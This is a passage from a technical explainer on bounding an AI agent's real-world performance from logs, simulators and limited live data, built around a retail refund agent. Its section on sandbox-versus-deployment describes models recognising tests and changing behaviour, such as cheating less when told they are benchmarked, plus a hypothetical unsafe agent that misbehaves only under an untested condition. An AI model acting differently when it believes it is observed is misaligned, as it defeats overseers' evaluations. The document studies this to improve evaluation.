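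Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, study tasks that never end, where the score is the average reward per step. They compare how often the new policy and the logged one visit each visible state, and assume that the ratio of the two frequencies does not depend on the hidden fact. They say this assumption covers both hidden facts that change at random and those fixed for each person. The claim about fixed facts is doubtful, because if actions affect some people more than others, a change of policy will usually shift the two groups' visits by different amounts.

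Kallus and Zhou's bounds are sharp, meaning that every score in the range is possible given the logs and the assumptions. They tested the bounds on a random walk with a true score of 1.5. The policy that generated the logs, which corresponds to the staff, chose one action with probability 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the hidden fact, which corresponds to Λ = 3. The range contained the true score once the assumed limit reached 3. But the set of possible environments is not rectangular, so finding the ends of the range is a hard optimisation problem. Kallus and Zhou use a gradient method, which may stop before it reaches the true lower end.

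### What a limit of 2 means in different papers

Bennett, Kallus and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, instead limit the transition probabilities. They assume that each next state's real probability is between 1/Λ and Λ times its logged probability. The set of transition probabilities this allows is fully rectangular and, like Bruns-Smith's, requires confounders that are new at each step. It can also cover changes in the environment after the logs end, such as a new kind of fraud.

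Namkoong and colleagues limit the odds ratio between any two values of the hidden fact, whereas the marginal sensitivity model compares each value with the average. The same number therefore gives different lower bounds for the agent that approves every refund:

| Limit | Odds compared with the average | Odds compared between any two values | Next-state probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
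| 5 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| None | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |

With no limit, the last column falls to 0 because this model doesn't use the fact that half of the requests already led to approvals with known results. An evaluator worried only about the photographs can use that fact. Given the weights above, a limit of 2 on the odds allows next-state probabilities to rise by a factor of at most 1.5, and entering 1.5 in Bennett and colleagues' model gives 0.85 again.

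Bennett and colleagues applied their method to a simulator-to-reality problem by evaluating a treatment policy on data from a sepsis simulator that other researchers had trained on hospital records. On a scale from 0 to 1, the policy's estimated worst score was 0.532 with a deviation limit of 1, 0.515 with a limit of 2 and 0.338 with a limit of 4. Whether the policy looks safe therefore depends on the limit, which the data cannot determine. Bennett and colleagues say it is unclear whether deviations as large as 4 are reasonable.

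Their estimator also comes with a confidence interval, so the evaluator can allow for finite data and confounding together.

### Recovering the exact score from proxies

Sometimes the logs contain enough information about the hidden state to recover the exact score. Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit proposed a way to do this for POMDPs in *Off-policy evaluation in partially observable environments* (2019), using earlier and later observations as proxies for the hidden state.

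Suppose the hidden fact is whether the item is damaged, as it is in half of all cases. The staff approve 90% of requests for damaged items and 10% of the others. Approved refunds end well 95% of the time if the item is damaged and 45% if it isn't. In the logs, the staff again approved half of all requests and 90% of approvals ended well, but the agent that always approves would score 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.70.

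The evaluator can't see the damage but has two proxies. One is whether the customer's opening message contains the word "smashed". The other is whether the courier's scanner flagged the parcel, which the staff never saw. Among approved refunds, the logs show:

| Opening message | Ended well | Scanner flagged the parcel |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "smashed" | 93.5% | 78.5% |
| Does not | 83.6% | 68.6% |

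The evaluator now looks for a bridge function, which assigns a number to each scanner result so that the average of these numbers matches the success rate in both rows. Writing b₁ for a flagged parcel and b₀ for an unflagged one,

0.785 b₁ + 0.215 b₀ = 0.935 and 0.686 b₁ + 0.314 b₀ = 0.836.

The solution is b₁ = 1.15 and b₀ = 0.15. These are not probabilities, but they average 0.95 over damaged items and 0.45 over undamaged ones, so the bridge function accounts for damage even though no one observed it. The scanner flagged 55% of all parcels, counting those whose refunds the staff refused. The agent's score is therefore 0.55 × 1.15 + 0.45 × 0.15 = 0.70, which is correct.

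*A Minimax Learning Approach to Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) extends bridge functions to confounded POMDPs with many steps. It fits them by repeatedly finding the equation that the current candidate violates most and correcting the candidate.

The calculation assumes that the scanner result depends on the damage but, once the damage is known, not on the message or the staff's decision. It also assumes that the opening message is related to how an approved refund ends only through the damage. If customers who write "smashed" are more likely to dispute a payment than others with the same damage, the answer will be wrong. The proxies must also distinguish all the relevant hidden states. A scanner with two possible results cannot distinguish three kinds of damage that lead to three different success rates. Kallus and Zhou describe the corresponding condition in Tennenholtz's work as requiring,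 in a sense, a proxy for every hidden confounder.

The evaluator can use the logs to test some of these assumptions. If the scanner flagged parcels equally often in both rows of the table, the two equations would have no unique solution, and the evaluator would know that the proxies were too weak. A third kind of opening message would add a third equation, and if no bridge function satisfied all three, at least one assumption would be false. Finding a function that satisfies all three is weaker evidence that the assumptions hold, because several proxies can share the same fault. The evaluator cannot use the logs to rule out a further hidden reason for the staff's decisions.

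Even good proxies can give imprecise estimates, because the method divides one small difference by another. With 2,000 cases, 1,000 of them approvals, the estimate of 0.70 would have a standard error of about 0.07. The simple success rate of the approvals has a standard error of about 0.01, but it estimates the wrong quantity.

### Simulators that average over a hidden fact

A simulator can fail because of hidden state even if its training data had no confounding. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) considers a simulator that reproduces average past behaviour exactly but has no variable for a hidden fact that affects outcomes. The simulator becomes wrong when the distribution of that fact changes. For example, a simulator fitted when 2% of claims were fraudulent will overstate an agent's score if that share rises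 to 10%.

The retailer might detect such a change from ordinary use. Suppose the current agent approves only small claims, and these approvals succeed for 98% of honest customers and 20% of fraudulent ones. If the observed success rate is 90.2%, the share of fraud must be 10%. If approving large claims would succeed for 97% of honest customers and 5% of fraudulent ones, the retailer can calculate an overall success rate of 87.8% for large claims, even though the agent has never approved one.

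Parikh and colleagues prove that, with K hidden types and known success rates for each, the observed averages determine the types' shares exactly when a matrix built from those rates has rank K. The matrix has a row of success rates for each combination of situation and action in the data, plus a row of ones because the shares must sum to 1. In the example, small claims would not help determine the shares if both types had the same success rate on them. With three types, the data would need to include at least two kinds of action with suitably different success rates. The theorem also assumes that the shares are the same in every visible situation, which is questionable here because fraudsters probably prefer large claims.

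Without such a structure, the data provide no information about untried actions. In the model of Parikh and colleagues, recalibration therefore does not change the simulator's prediction for such an action, however wrong it has become. Two deployments that differ only in the results of untried actions produce identical records, so no statistical test can distinguish them until somebody tries one of those actions.

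### When the evaluator needs a randomised test

The retailer could settle the question of the photographs by letting the staff decide as usual and then overriding 200 of their refusals, chosen at random. The hidden fact then has no influence on which refusals are overridden, so the results estimate how refused refunds would have ended. If 60% end well, the estimated score of the agent that approves everything is 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.75. Sampling error in the 200 overrides gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.72 to 0.78, if the logs are large enough to make the error in the other half negligible. This interval is narrower than the range for Λ = 2, requires no limit on the confounding, and shows that the agent falls short of the required 80%.

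If each refund is worth £30, the 80 that end badly cost about £2,400. A retailer may consider that cheap, but a hospital would need strong reasons to doubt that antibiotics help before it could withhold them from randomly chosen patients for the same purpose. Kallus and Zhou recommend using sensitivity analysis to decide whether to collect more data or run a trial, not to replace a trial.

Parikh and colleagues find two cases in which such a test can be worth its cost to an operator who wants the highest total reward. In the first, ordinary data are consistent with different values of the hidden shares, and the best action depends on which values are correct. In the second, the shares are still changing and recalibration lags behind. If every distribution consistent with the data leads to the same decision, the test costs money without changing the decision. Parikh and colleagues also prove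 that an operator cannot detect a change in untried actions without losing some reward when nothing has changed, because detection requires trying a worse action.

A simulated fleet of 999 vending machines illustrates the theory. When wrong orders were expensive and a largely unobserved rise in demand affected many machines, a strategy that included small randomised tests earned a median of 72% more than the original policy, compared with 51% for recalibration alone. When nothing had changed, the tests usually cost about 2% of the original policy's value. Using the simulator to choose where to test did no better than choosing at random, so the simulator was mainly useful for deciding whether to test and estimating how much testing would cost. These figures come from one simulated system with three demand levels. An evaluator who needs a lower bound on the score may also want a test even when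 it would not raise the operator's income.

### Who could justify a value of Λ

Where no randomised test is possible, someone has to argue for a limit. Namkoong and colleagues recommend consulting experts, such as the doctors who made the recorded decisions. The retailer could similarly ask its refund staff how much the photographs influenced them. It could also keep the photographs for a sample of new cases and compare approval rates between cases with similar text but different photographs.

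If Λ = 3, the chance of refusal must be at least 25% even when the photograph shows a shattered item, and the chance of approval must be at least 25% even when it shows an intact one. Staff who consistently follow the photographs will exceed any moderate limit on Λ. In the proxy example, where staff approved 90% of damaged items and 10% of the others, Λ was 9 and the guaranteed score was only 0.50. Good human judgement therefore makes the logs less useful for evaluating an agent that lacks the same information.

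Analysts sometimes estimate a plausible limit by hiding a recorded variable and measuring how much that shifts the odds. If hiding the order value shifts the odds by a factor of 1.8, they might argue that the photographs are unlikely to shift them much more. This argument is weak for refunds, because the retailer presumably asked for photographs when the recorded facts were not enough to decide.

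Reporting the design sensitivity is usually easier than defending one value of Λ. The retailer can say that its conclusion holds up to Λ = 3 and ask the staff whether the photographs could have shifted the odds by more than that. If an agent does work that no human has logged, there may be nobody to ask and no earlier decisions to estimate from.

If an AI agent made the earlier decisions, the retailer can ensure that Λ equals 1 by recording the probability of each action and every input to the agent, including retrieved documents, tool results and any instructions the software adds. Namkoong and colleagues note that even automated systems in technology companies depend on features that nobody logs. The problem can also return if a supervisor looks at the photograph and stops some of the agent's refunds, because the remaining approvals are then a selected group. The retailer therefore needs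 to log what the supervisor saw as well.

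## When the agent can tell the sandbox from deployment

The refund staff could see photographs that the evaluator could not. An agent under test may also notice things the evaluator has overlooked. For example, every sandbox order might date from the same month, or the simulated customer might always write in complete sentences. If such clues are enough to tell a sandbox case from a live one, the total variation distance between the distributions of sandbox and live episodes must be large. The agent may also behave differently in the sandbox than in deployment.

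### Distance as the accuracy of the best guess

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to pick either a sandbox transcript or a live one, and a judge has to guess which it is. Let A be the set of transcripts that the judge calls "sandbox". The judge is right when a sandbox transcript falls in A or a live one falls outside it, so

accuracy = ½ P_sandbox(A) + ½ (1 − P_live(A)) = ½ + ½ (P_sandbox(A) − P_live(A)).

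The total variation distance is the largest value the last bracket can take over all sets A, so the best possible judge is right with probability ½ + ½ × distance. In the earlier example, simulated customers supplied an order number 95% of the time and real ones 80%. A judge who says "sandbox" whenever the customer supplies the number is right 57.5% of the time, which corresponds to a distance of 0.15. *Distributional Generalization* (2020) also describes the distance as the advantage of the best distinguisher.

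An imperfect judge is still useful, because the distance is at least 2 × accuracy − 1 for any judge. *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) gives a short proof. If a judge is right 80% of the time, for example, the distance is at least 0.6. If a judge does no better than chance, the distance could still be above zero, since a better judge may exist.

The judge's accuracy has to be measured on transcripts it did not train on, and the estimate has sampling error. If the judge is right about 160 of 200 new transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy starts at about 0.745, which supports a lower bound of only 0.49 on the distance. Michel and Näf (2020) construct bounds of this kind in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*.

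The simulation lemma's bound on the gap, 1 − (1 − e)^H, is also an upper bound on the distance between whole episodes, as is the weighted sum of errors. If a judge shows that this distance is at least 0.6, neither bound is valid if it is below 0.6. A retailer that assumed an error of at most 0.01 per step would calculate a bound of 0.18 over 20 steps, but a judge with a true accuracy above 59% would disprove the assumption. At 80% accuracy, the error in at least one situation must be about 0.045 or more.

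### Clues that the agent acts on

A distance of 0.6 doesn't prove there is a gap. As with the loyalty numbers, the distance can be 1 even if the agent ignores the clue and scores the same in the sandbox and in deployment.

An evaluator might therefore want to count only the differences that matter to performance. Total variation distance compares two distributions on every possible test of a transcript, and *Distributional Generalization* also defines a smaller distance that uses only a chosen family of tests. If the family contains only the agent's score, the restricted distance is the size of the gap, which the evaluator doesn't know. The retailer would instead keep a few features that seem relevant, such as whether the customer gave an order number and whether the tool worked. If simulated and real replies differed by at most 0.003 per step on those features, the lemma would give a bound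 of about 0.06.

This bound is valid only if the agent ignores every feature the retailer left out. Suppose every sandbox order number begins with T and no live one does. When the agent sees the T, it checks the order twice and succeeds 90% of the time. It checks other orders once and succeeds 60% of the time. Even if the replies matched perfectly on every feature the retailer kept, the gap would still be 30 percentage points. The letter affects performance only because the agent acts on it, so the evaluator can't find out which features matter by studying the environment alone.

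Agents usually recognise tests imperfectly. Let r_sandbox and r_live be the shares of episodes that the agent treats as a test, and let v be the amount by which doing so raises its expected score. If nothing else differs between the two environments,

gap = (r_sandbox − r_live) × v.

With rates of 80% and 10% and v = 0.30, the gap is 0.21. The difference between the rates cannot exceed the total variation distance. If v is negative, the sandbox understates the agent's performance.

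Robust models can give a bound below 0.6 because they account for how much harm each mismatch does. If the error is 0.045 per step and the agent always keeps 80% of its chance of success after a bad reply, as assumed earlier, the robust value is about 0.75 and the bound is 0.15. But the retailer supported that assumption partly by inserting faults in the sandbox, and an agent that recovers well when it suspects a test may recover less well with real customers.

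### A condition that tests almost never produce

A judge needs transcripts from both environments. Before release, the evaluator may have only sandbox results, and Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how wrong an estimate of deployed performance can then be. He assumes the following:

- The evaluator runs m independent test cases and sees only the agent's outputs.
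- Some condition occurs in a test case with probability at most ε and in a deployed case with probability at least δ, where δ is larger than ε.
- The agent may be safe or unsafe, and the unsafe one behaves exactly like the safe one unless the condition occurs.
- When the condition occurs, the unsafe agent's expected loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, differs by L from its usual loss.

For at least one of the two agents, the expected error of any estimate is then at least

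(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

The proof uses the coupling from the simulation lemma, with test cases in place of steps. Each case reveals a difference between the two agents with probability at most ε, so all m results match with probability at least (1 − ε)^m. When they match, the evaluator must give both agents the same estimate, but their deployed losses differ by at least δL, so the estimate is wrong by at least δL/2 for one of them. This argument would justify dividing by 2 instead of 4. Srivastava's bound is smaller because he counts an error only when the estimate falls nearer to the wrong agent's loss.

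Suppose the condition occurs in one sandbox case in 10,000 and one live case in five, and lowers the unsafe refund agent's chance of success by 50 percentage points. The unsafe agent's deployed score is then 10 points below the safe agent's. With ε = 0.0001, δ = 0.2, L = 0.5 and m = 1,000, the bound is 0.025 × 0.905, or about 0.023. The condition has a 90% chance of never occurring in the 1,000 sandbox cases.

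To have a 95% chance of encountering the condition at least once, the retailer needs ln(20)/0.0001 cases, or about 30,000. A single failure would still be little evidence, and encountering the condition 100 times would take about a million cases. If the sandbox never produces the condition, the bound stays at 0.025 however many cases the retailer runs.

A retailer who knew the condition could put it into every test case. This is easy if the condition is an unusual payment method, but much harder if it is that nothing in the episode looks like a test to the agent.

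If the evaluator chooses each test based on earlier results, the bound falls to (εL/4)(1 − mε). For the same numbers, this is about 0.00001, roughly 2,000 times smaller than before. Srivastava scatters the condition at random among all possible inputs to stop such an evaluator from searching for it, but then the condition also occurs in deployment with an average probability of only ε. Srivastava adds a cryptographic assumption to restore a large difference between testing and deployment.

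Srivastava's paper is a single-author preprint, and one later proof still contains an abandoned calculation and a note that the theorem had to change. The proof of the main bound is short and standard, and doesn't depend on the later one. The four assumptions are more open to doubt than this proof. Srivastava says his worst-case construction does not imply that ordinary trained models behave this way.

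### How often models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 language models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each transcript, the model answered up to five questions about whether it came from a test. The team had used a fifth of the data to select each model's questions from a list of 20. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

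AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 would be chance. The reported values ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Like accuracy, AUROC gives a lower bound on the distance d, because it cannot exceed 1 − (1 − d)²/2. Ignoring sampling error, an AUROC of 0.89 therefore implies a distance of at least 0.53, and 0.76 implies at least 0.31.

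These distances are between a mixed collection of tests and a mixed collection of real transcripts, not between one sandbox and the deployment it imitates. Most of the tests were short exchanges, while many of the real transcripts were long coding sessions, so the models may partly have been recognising the kind of task. The models were also answering a direct question, so Li and colleagues treat the results as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, provided the model answers honestly.

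When the team had six models judge one another's real transcripts, every judge rated those from Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and which model wrote a transcript explained 11% of the variation in scores. Replacing up to nine of the last messages with another model's did not remove the effect. The same effect would be a problem for a retailer who compared the new agent's sandbox transcripts with the old agent's live ones, because a judge that accurately told them apart might only be detecting the change of agent.

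Researchers can also count how often a model's written reasoning mentions being tested. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI did this for six models in November 2026, as reported in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). They compared a safety test of whether agents respect warnings with similar real sessions from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. The two rates therefore differ by at least 33.5 points for every model, which alone implies a distance of at least 0.335. Some of this gap may come from differences in the tasks, because the matching was approximate.

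Other tests are harder to recognise. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model mentions being tested in its developer's safety evaluations and in ordinary traffic. The rates were similar except in an evaluation of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. But the report notes that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic also thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

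Anthropic has examined models' internal activity during automated audits for signs that they recognize a test without saying so. According to figures quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test, and to let this affect a real choice, in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These rates depend on another model's interpretation of the internal evidence, and there is no comparable rate for real use.

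Srivastava's bound depends heavily on whether a model that doesn't mention being tested has failed to notice the test. In the OpenAI study, even the model that most often mentioned tests said nothing about them in 16.3% of test cases. If it mistook all of those cases for real use, ε would be 0.163, and the chance of missing the condition in 20 cases would be only 3%. If it recognised nearly all of them as tests without saying so, ε could be tiny and the bound would barely shrink.

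A more capable agent can notice more of the differences between a given sandbox and deployment, even though the differences themselves stay the same. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that a simulated environment may seem realistic to one generation of models and artificial to the next, even when it is built from real conversations. A retailer therefore can't assume that a new agent will mistake a sandbox for deployment just because its old agent did.

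### How much recognition changes the score

The gap formula also requires v, the effect of recognition on the score. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) estimated something close to v by adding a line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. If an agent recognised 80% of sandbox episodes and suspected a test in 10% of live ones, an effect of 27 points would produce a gap of 0.19, more than twice what the retailer can tolerate, and an effect of 4 points a gap of about 0.03. The experiment covered one environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

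Recognizing a test can also lower an agent's score. In Hsu and Arnesen's study, all six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. A model's belief about the test's purpose seems to have mattered more than whether it noticed the test. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly inferred that they should respect the warning, but in only 22.8% when they thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions. The effect of recognition therefore varies in size and direction, even within one test. OpenAI adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in production. Such a test can help a retailer choose between agents, but it does not bound the gap between either agent's test score and its deployed performance.

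Several studies have found that test awareness has little or no effect on models' behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' statements that they were being tested had little influence on what they did. Sheshadri and colleagues tested 25 models in 2025, and only five changed their compliance with requests by more than 1%, according to *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026). However, *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* cites a finding by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute that stated awareness inflates measured safety. The results may differ because, as Nayan and colleagues found, recognising a test and acting on it are separate abilities. Given this disagreement, an evaluator can't use a value of v measured on another model.

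It is hard to measure v directly because an evaluator can easily make a sandbox look more like a test but can't be sure of making it look real. If the agent already suspects a test, adding a line that confirms it may barely change the agent's behavior, and the measured effect will then be too small. Hua and colleagues avoided this problem in 2025 by changing a model's internal activations, after which it behaved in a test as it did with real users. They could check the result because they had trained the model to behave differently in tests. A retailer that rents its model from a supplier usually has no access to the activations and doesn't know how the agent would behave if it believed the customer was real.

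## How much real-world data each kind of bound needs

Every bound so far needs a limit on the simulator's error, and the evaluator can justify that limit only with evidence from real customers and live tools. Suppose the retailer can run only a limited number of real cases before the full release. It could use them to estimate the simulator's error at each step, then use that estimate in the simulation lemma or a robust model. Or it could let the agent handle whole cases and count how often it succeeds, which takes far less data when there is only one agent to evaluate.

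### Estimating the error at one step

Suppose the retailer sorts replies into m categories and has collected n independent real replies to one situation, such as a request for the order number. The share of replies in each category will differ somewhat from its true probability. Chow and colleagues set the size of their uncertainty set with the Weissman inequality, which limits the chance of a large difference. Written for total variation distance, it is

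P(distance ≥ e) ≤ (2^m − 2) exp(−2ne²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives a limit that holds with 95% confidence:

e = √( ln((2^m − 2)/0.05) / (2n) ).

With 10 categories and 100 replies, e is about 0.22. The lemma then bounds the gap over 20 steps at 0.99, which is too loose to be useful. The retailer needs about 50,000 real replies to that one situation to reduce e to 0.01, and about 310,000 to reduce it to 0.004, the level required to guarantee 80% success under the lemma.

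If the ten categories are equally common, a sharper inequality could reduce the 50,000 replies needed by a factor of three or four at most. After 14,000 replies, the observed shares are typically still about 0.01 from the true probabilities.

These figures also assume that the simulator uses the observed shares as its probabilities. If a language model plays the customer, the retailer must add to them the distance between the model's replies and the observed shares. Even a perfect simulator would typically be about 0.12 from the shares in a sample of 100, so the retailer could show only that the simulator's error was at most about 0.34.

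The limit must hold in every situation at once, so Chow and colleagues divide the permitted 5% chance that it fails among all combinations of situation and action. The data needed for each combination grows only with the logarithm of the number of combinations. With 60 combinations, keeping the error to 0.01 takes about 70,000 replies per combination instead of 50,000, which brings the total to about 4.2 million.

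Predictable tools need far fewer live calls to check. If the sandbox tool always returns "done" in a given situation, its error there is the probability that the live tool returns anything else. After 299 live calls that all return "done", the retailer can be 95% confident that this probability is at most 0.01, provided the calls are independent and nobody changes the tool afterwards.

### Histories that almost never repeat

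In the lemma for language-model agents, a "situation" is the whole history of the case, so the retailer would need thousands of replies to the same transcript. Even if customers had only ten equally likely replies at each step, 100,000 logged cases would average ten per possible history after four replies. After six, possible histories would outnumber cases ten to one. Real messages vary much more, so most transcripts are unique after the first message or two.

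If each history occurs only once, the retailer can't even estimate the average error. Suppose the simulated customer accepts an offer of an exchange half the time, whatever came before. Real customers might do the same, in which case the simulator's error is 0. Or the earlier messages might determine the answer, so that customers always accept after half of the histories and always refuse after the rest, in which case the error is 0.5 after every history. Either way, half of the customers in the logs accept and no history appears twice, so the retailer can't tell the two cases apart without guessing which detail of the history matters.

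The usual solution is to group histories, such as all cases in which the agent has just offered an exchange, and treat the replies in each group as repeated observations. This assumes that the details the grouping ignores do not affect the reply. Suppose real customers accept every exchange offered for a gift and refuse all others, while simulated customers accept half of offers whether or not the purchase was a gift. If half of the logged offers were for gifts, the group's measured error is 0. But if a new agent offers exchanges only for purchases that were not gifts, simulated customers will accept half of its offers and real customers will accept none.

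### A simulation built from one real attempt

In *Memphis*, Ahmed and Khalil (2026) describe an attempt to ground a simulated evaluation in real observations. In October 2026, they put OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol in charge of two paid workers in Cairo for five shifts. The model sent them instructions by chat and had 7,000 Egyptian pounds to spend on making as many USB desk lamps as possible. The workers bought an LED module, a socket and a cable, which a technician wired together for 50 pounds. A phone stand costing 180 pounds held the light. The model bought only one of the five stands in the shop. It later sent parts for six more lights to a technician on the other side of the city, but it never got enough stands for them and finished with two lamps.

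Ahmed and Khalil then built Memphis, a simulation of the first two shifts. A second instance of GPT-6.1 Sol, which they call the world model, plays the workers, the shops and the rest of the city. It works from a file of facts, including the stock and prices the workers saw at 23 businesses. For things the workers did not see, such as the stock of other shops, a program draws new values from plausible ranges for each simulated city.

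They also counted setbacks in the real chats and instructed the world model to reproduce the rates. For example, in 12 of 19 cases a shop could not supply an item when a worker first asked for it. When the world model generated the workers' mistakes itself, they were all trivial, so a separate program draws the mistakes at random. In the finished simulation, GPT-6.1 Sol delivered an average of 1.0 lamp per trial. With a page of advice on where to buy parts and who could wire them, it averaged 9.2.

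Their theoretical bound is a version of the weighted simulation lemma, so the simulator has to be accurate only in the situations that this agent reaches. That is why they built it from the model's own attempt. They trace the error at each step to three sources:

- Bias is the world model's departure from the facts it was given. More real observations would not reduce it, but an auditor can find it by comparing a trial with the file.
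- Estimation error comes from having few observations of a situation the workers did meet. Technicians missed a promised time in 3 of 5 cases, for example, which gives a 90% interval for the true rate of 0.27 to 0.85. Ahmed and Khalil calculate that narrowing this to plus or minus 0.1 would take about 65 cases, or 13 evaluations like the one in Cairo.
- Coverage error arises in situations the workers never met. Only observing more of the city reduces it, and none of the study's checks measures it.

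They come closest to measuring coverage by counting businesses in the simulation's logs. With the advice, 75% of the log entries that name a business mention none other than the 23 real ones, compared with 67% without it. They warn that both figures overstate coverage, partly because 59 of the values recorded for those 23 businesses also came from ranges.

To look for bias, a separate instance of Claude Opus 5.5 audited each trial against the file. In seven of the ten final trials, it judged that nothing outside the agent's control had changed the number of lamps. A human review of four audits upheld three of the verdicts and 13 of the 19 individual findings, so the audits are useful but not very reliable.

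Ahmed and Khalil compared how often eight kinds of setback occurred in the simulation and in Cairo to look for estimation error. The 90% intervals overlapped for six of them. The other two happened too often in the simulation. All 44 long car rides ran late, compared with 4 of 6 in Cairo, and 289 of 348 first requests for an item failed, compared with 12 of 19. Overlap is weak evidence that the rates match when there are so few real observations. For example, the interval from the Cairo data for how often a technician's wiring fails runs from 0.02 to 0.63, so almost any plausible simulated rate would overlap with it.

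One error that no audit could have flagged passed the overlap test. Shops and technicians missed 6 of 26 promised wiring times in the simulation, and the interval for this rate overlapped the real one. But all six misses came from a single shop that withdrew its offer to do the work. The simulated technicians who did the wiring kept all 20 of their promises, because the file described only one technician in the city as ever being late. The world model had followed the file correctly, so comparing its output with the file revealed nothing. The combined rate for shops and technicians hid the agent's reliance on technicians who were never late.

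Ahmed and Khalil estimated the effect by replaying the trials in which the agent had the advice. The one delay they could measure had lasted 30 to 60 minutes. If the other delays were that long, the agent would lose about 0.04 lamps per trial. If each delay on the day of collection lasted two hours, it would lose 1.2 to 2.3 lamps. So even after finding the error, they could estimate only roughly how much it had inflated the score.

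Ahmed and Khalil did not estimate the simulator's error at each step, and they state that their bound therefore gives no numerical guarantee on a score. Estimating the error would probably not have produced a useful guarantee anyway, because each trial involved 137 to 255 calls to the world model. If each call counts as a step with an error of only 0.01, the lemma allows a gap of 75% to 92% of the largest possible score. They also acknowledge that there is no evidence yet on whether an agent that scores well in Memphis would succeed with human workers. Their analysis is useful because it shows which kind of evidence would reduce each kind of error.

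### Counting successes over whole cases

The retailer avoids all these problems if it lets the agent handle n real cases and counts the successes. With confidence 1 − δ, the true success rate is at least the observed rate minus

√( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

For 100 cases and 95% confidence, this margin is about 0.12. It does not depend on the horizon, because each case produces one score between 0 and 1 whether it takes 20 steps or 2,000. The retailer does not have to define states, group histories or know what it cannot observe. In *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024) use the same margin for robots and stress that their bounds do not depend on the complexity of the system.

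The table compares the two uses of real data, assuming ten categories of reply and a case of 20 steps. The first column shows how many replies the retailer needs in each situation for the step method, and how many cases it needs in total for the whole-case method.

| Amount of real data | Limit on the error per step | Lemma's bound on the gap | Margin from whole cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 0.12 |
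| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.77 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| 50,000 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.005 |

When each case either succeeds or fails, an exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives a tighter bound than the general formula. If the agent succeeds in 87 of 100 real cases, the retailer can be 95% confident that its true success rate is at least 80%. An agent with a true rate of 90% has an 88% chance of reaching 87 successes, but one with a true rate of 85%, which also meets the retailer's requirement, will fall short about two times in three.

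The guarantee covers only cases like those in the trial. If the retailer tests the agent on small refunds in a quiet week, the result does not apply to large refunds in the week after Christmas. As with the lemma, the score needs a known limit. If one mistake could cost £1 million, the margin after 100 cases is about £122,000 a case.

Testing several agents requires a further correction. If the retailer tries 20 versions and releases the one with the best guarantee, that guarantee may be the best partly by luck. Vincent and colleagues show that its confidence can fall from 95% to 0.95^20, or 36%. To restore 95% confidence for the released version, the retailer has to calculate each version's guarantee at about 99.7% confidence, which raises the margin after 100 cases from 0.12 to 0.17.

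### Making 100 real cases go further

Real cases are expensive and sandbox cases are cheap, so it makes sense to combine them. Prediction-powered inference does this by running a few cases in both environments and using the difference to correct the average of many sandbox cases:

estimate = average of (real score − sandbox score) over the paired cases + average sandbox score over the other cases.

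Suppose the retailer collects 2,100 customer requests and builds a sandbox case from each. It picks 100 at random for the agent to handle for real as well, and staff handle the rest. The agent succeeds in 81 of those 100 for real and in 93 of their sandbox versions, so the correction is −0.12. It succeeds in 90% of the other 2,000 sandbox cases, which gives an estimate of 0.90 − 0.12 = 0.78. The real success rate of 0.81 on the 100 requests was probably a little high, because the agent's sandbox score of 93% on them, compared with 90% on the others, suggests that they were easier than average.

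The estimate is right on average however inaccurate the sandbox is. Sandbox accuracy affects only how much precision the retailer gains. What matters is the correlation ρ between real and sandbox scores across cases, which is high if the agent tends to fail on the same requests in both. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, multiply the sandbox scores by whatever number makes the estimate most precise. With n paired cases and k other sandbox cases, the variance of the estimate is then

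(1/n) × (1 − ρ² k/(k + n)) × the variance of real scores.

As k grows, the factor in the middle approaches 1 − ρ². At a correlation of 0.6, this limit is 0.64, so 100 real cases are worth at most 100/0.64, or about 156. With 900 other sandbox cases, they are worth about 148. With unlimited sandbox cases, 100 real cases would be worth only about 110 at a correlation of 0.3, but about 526 at 0.9.

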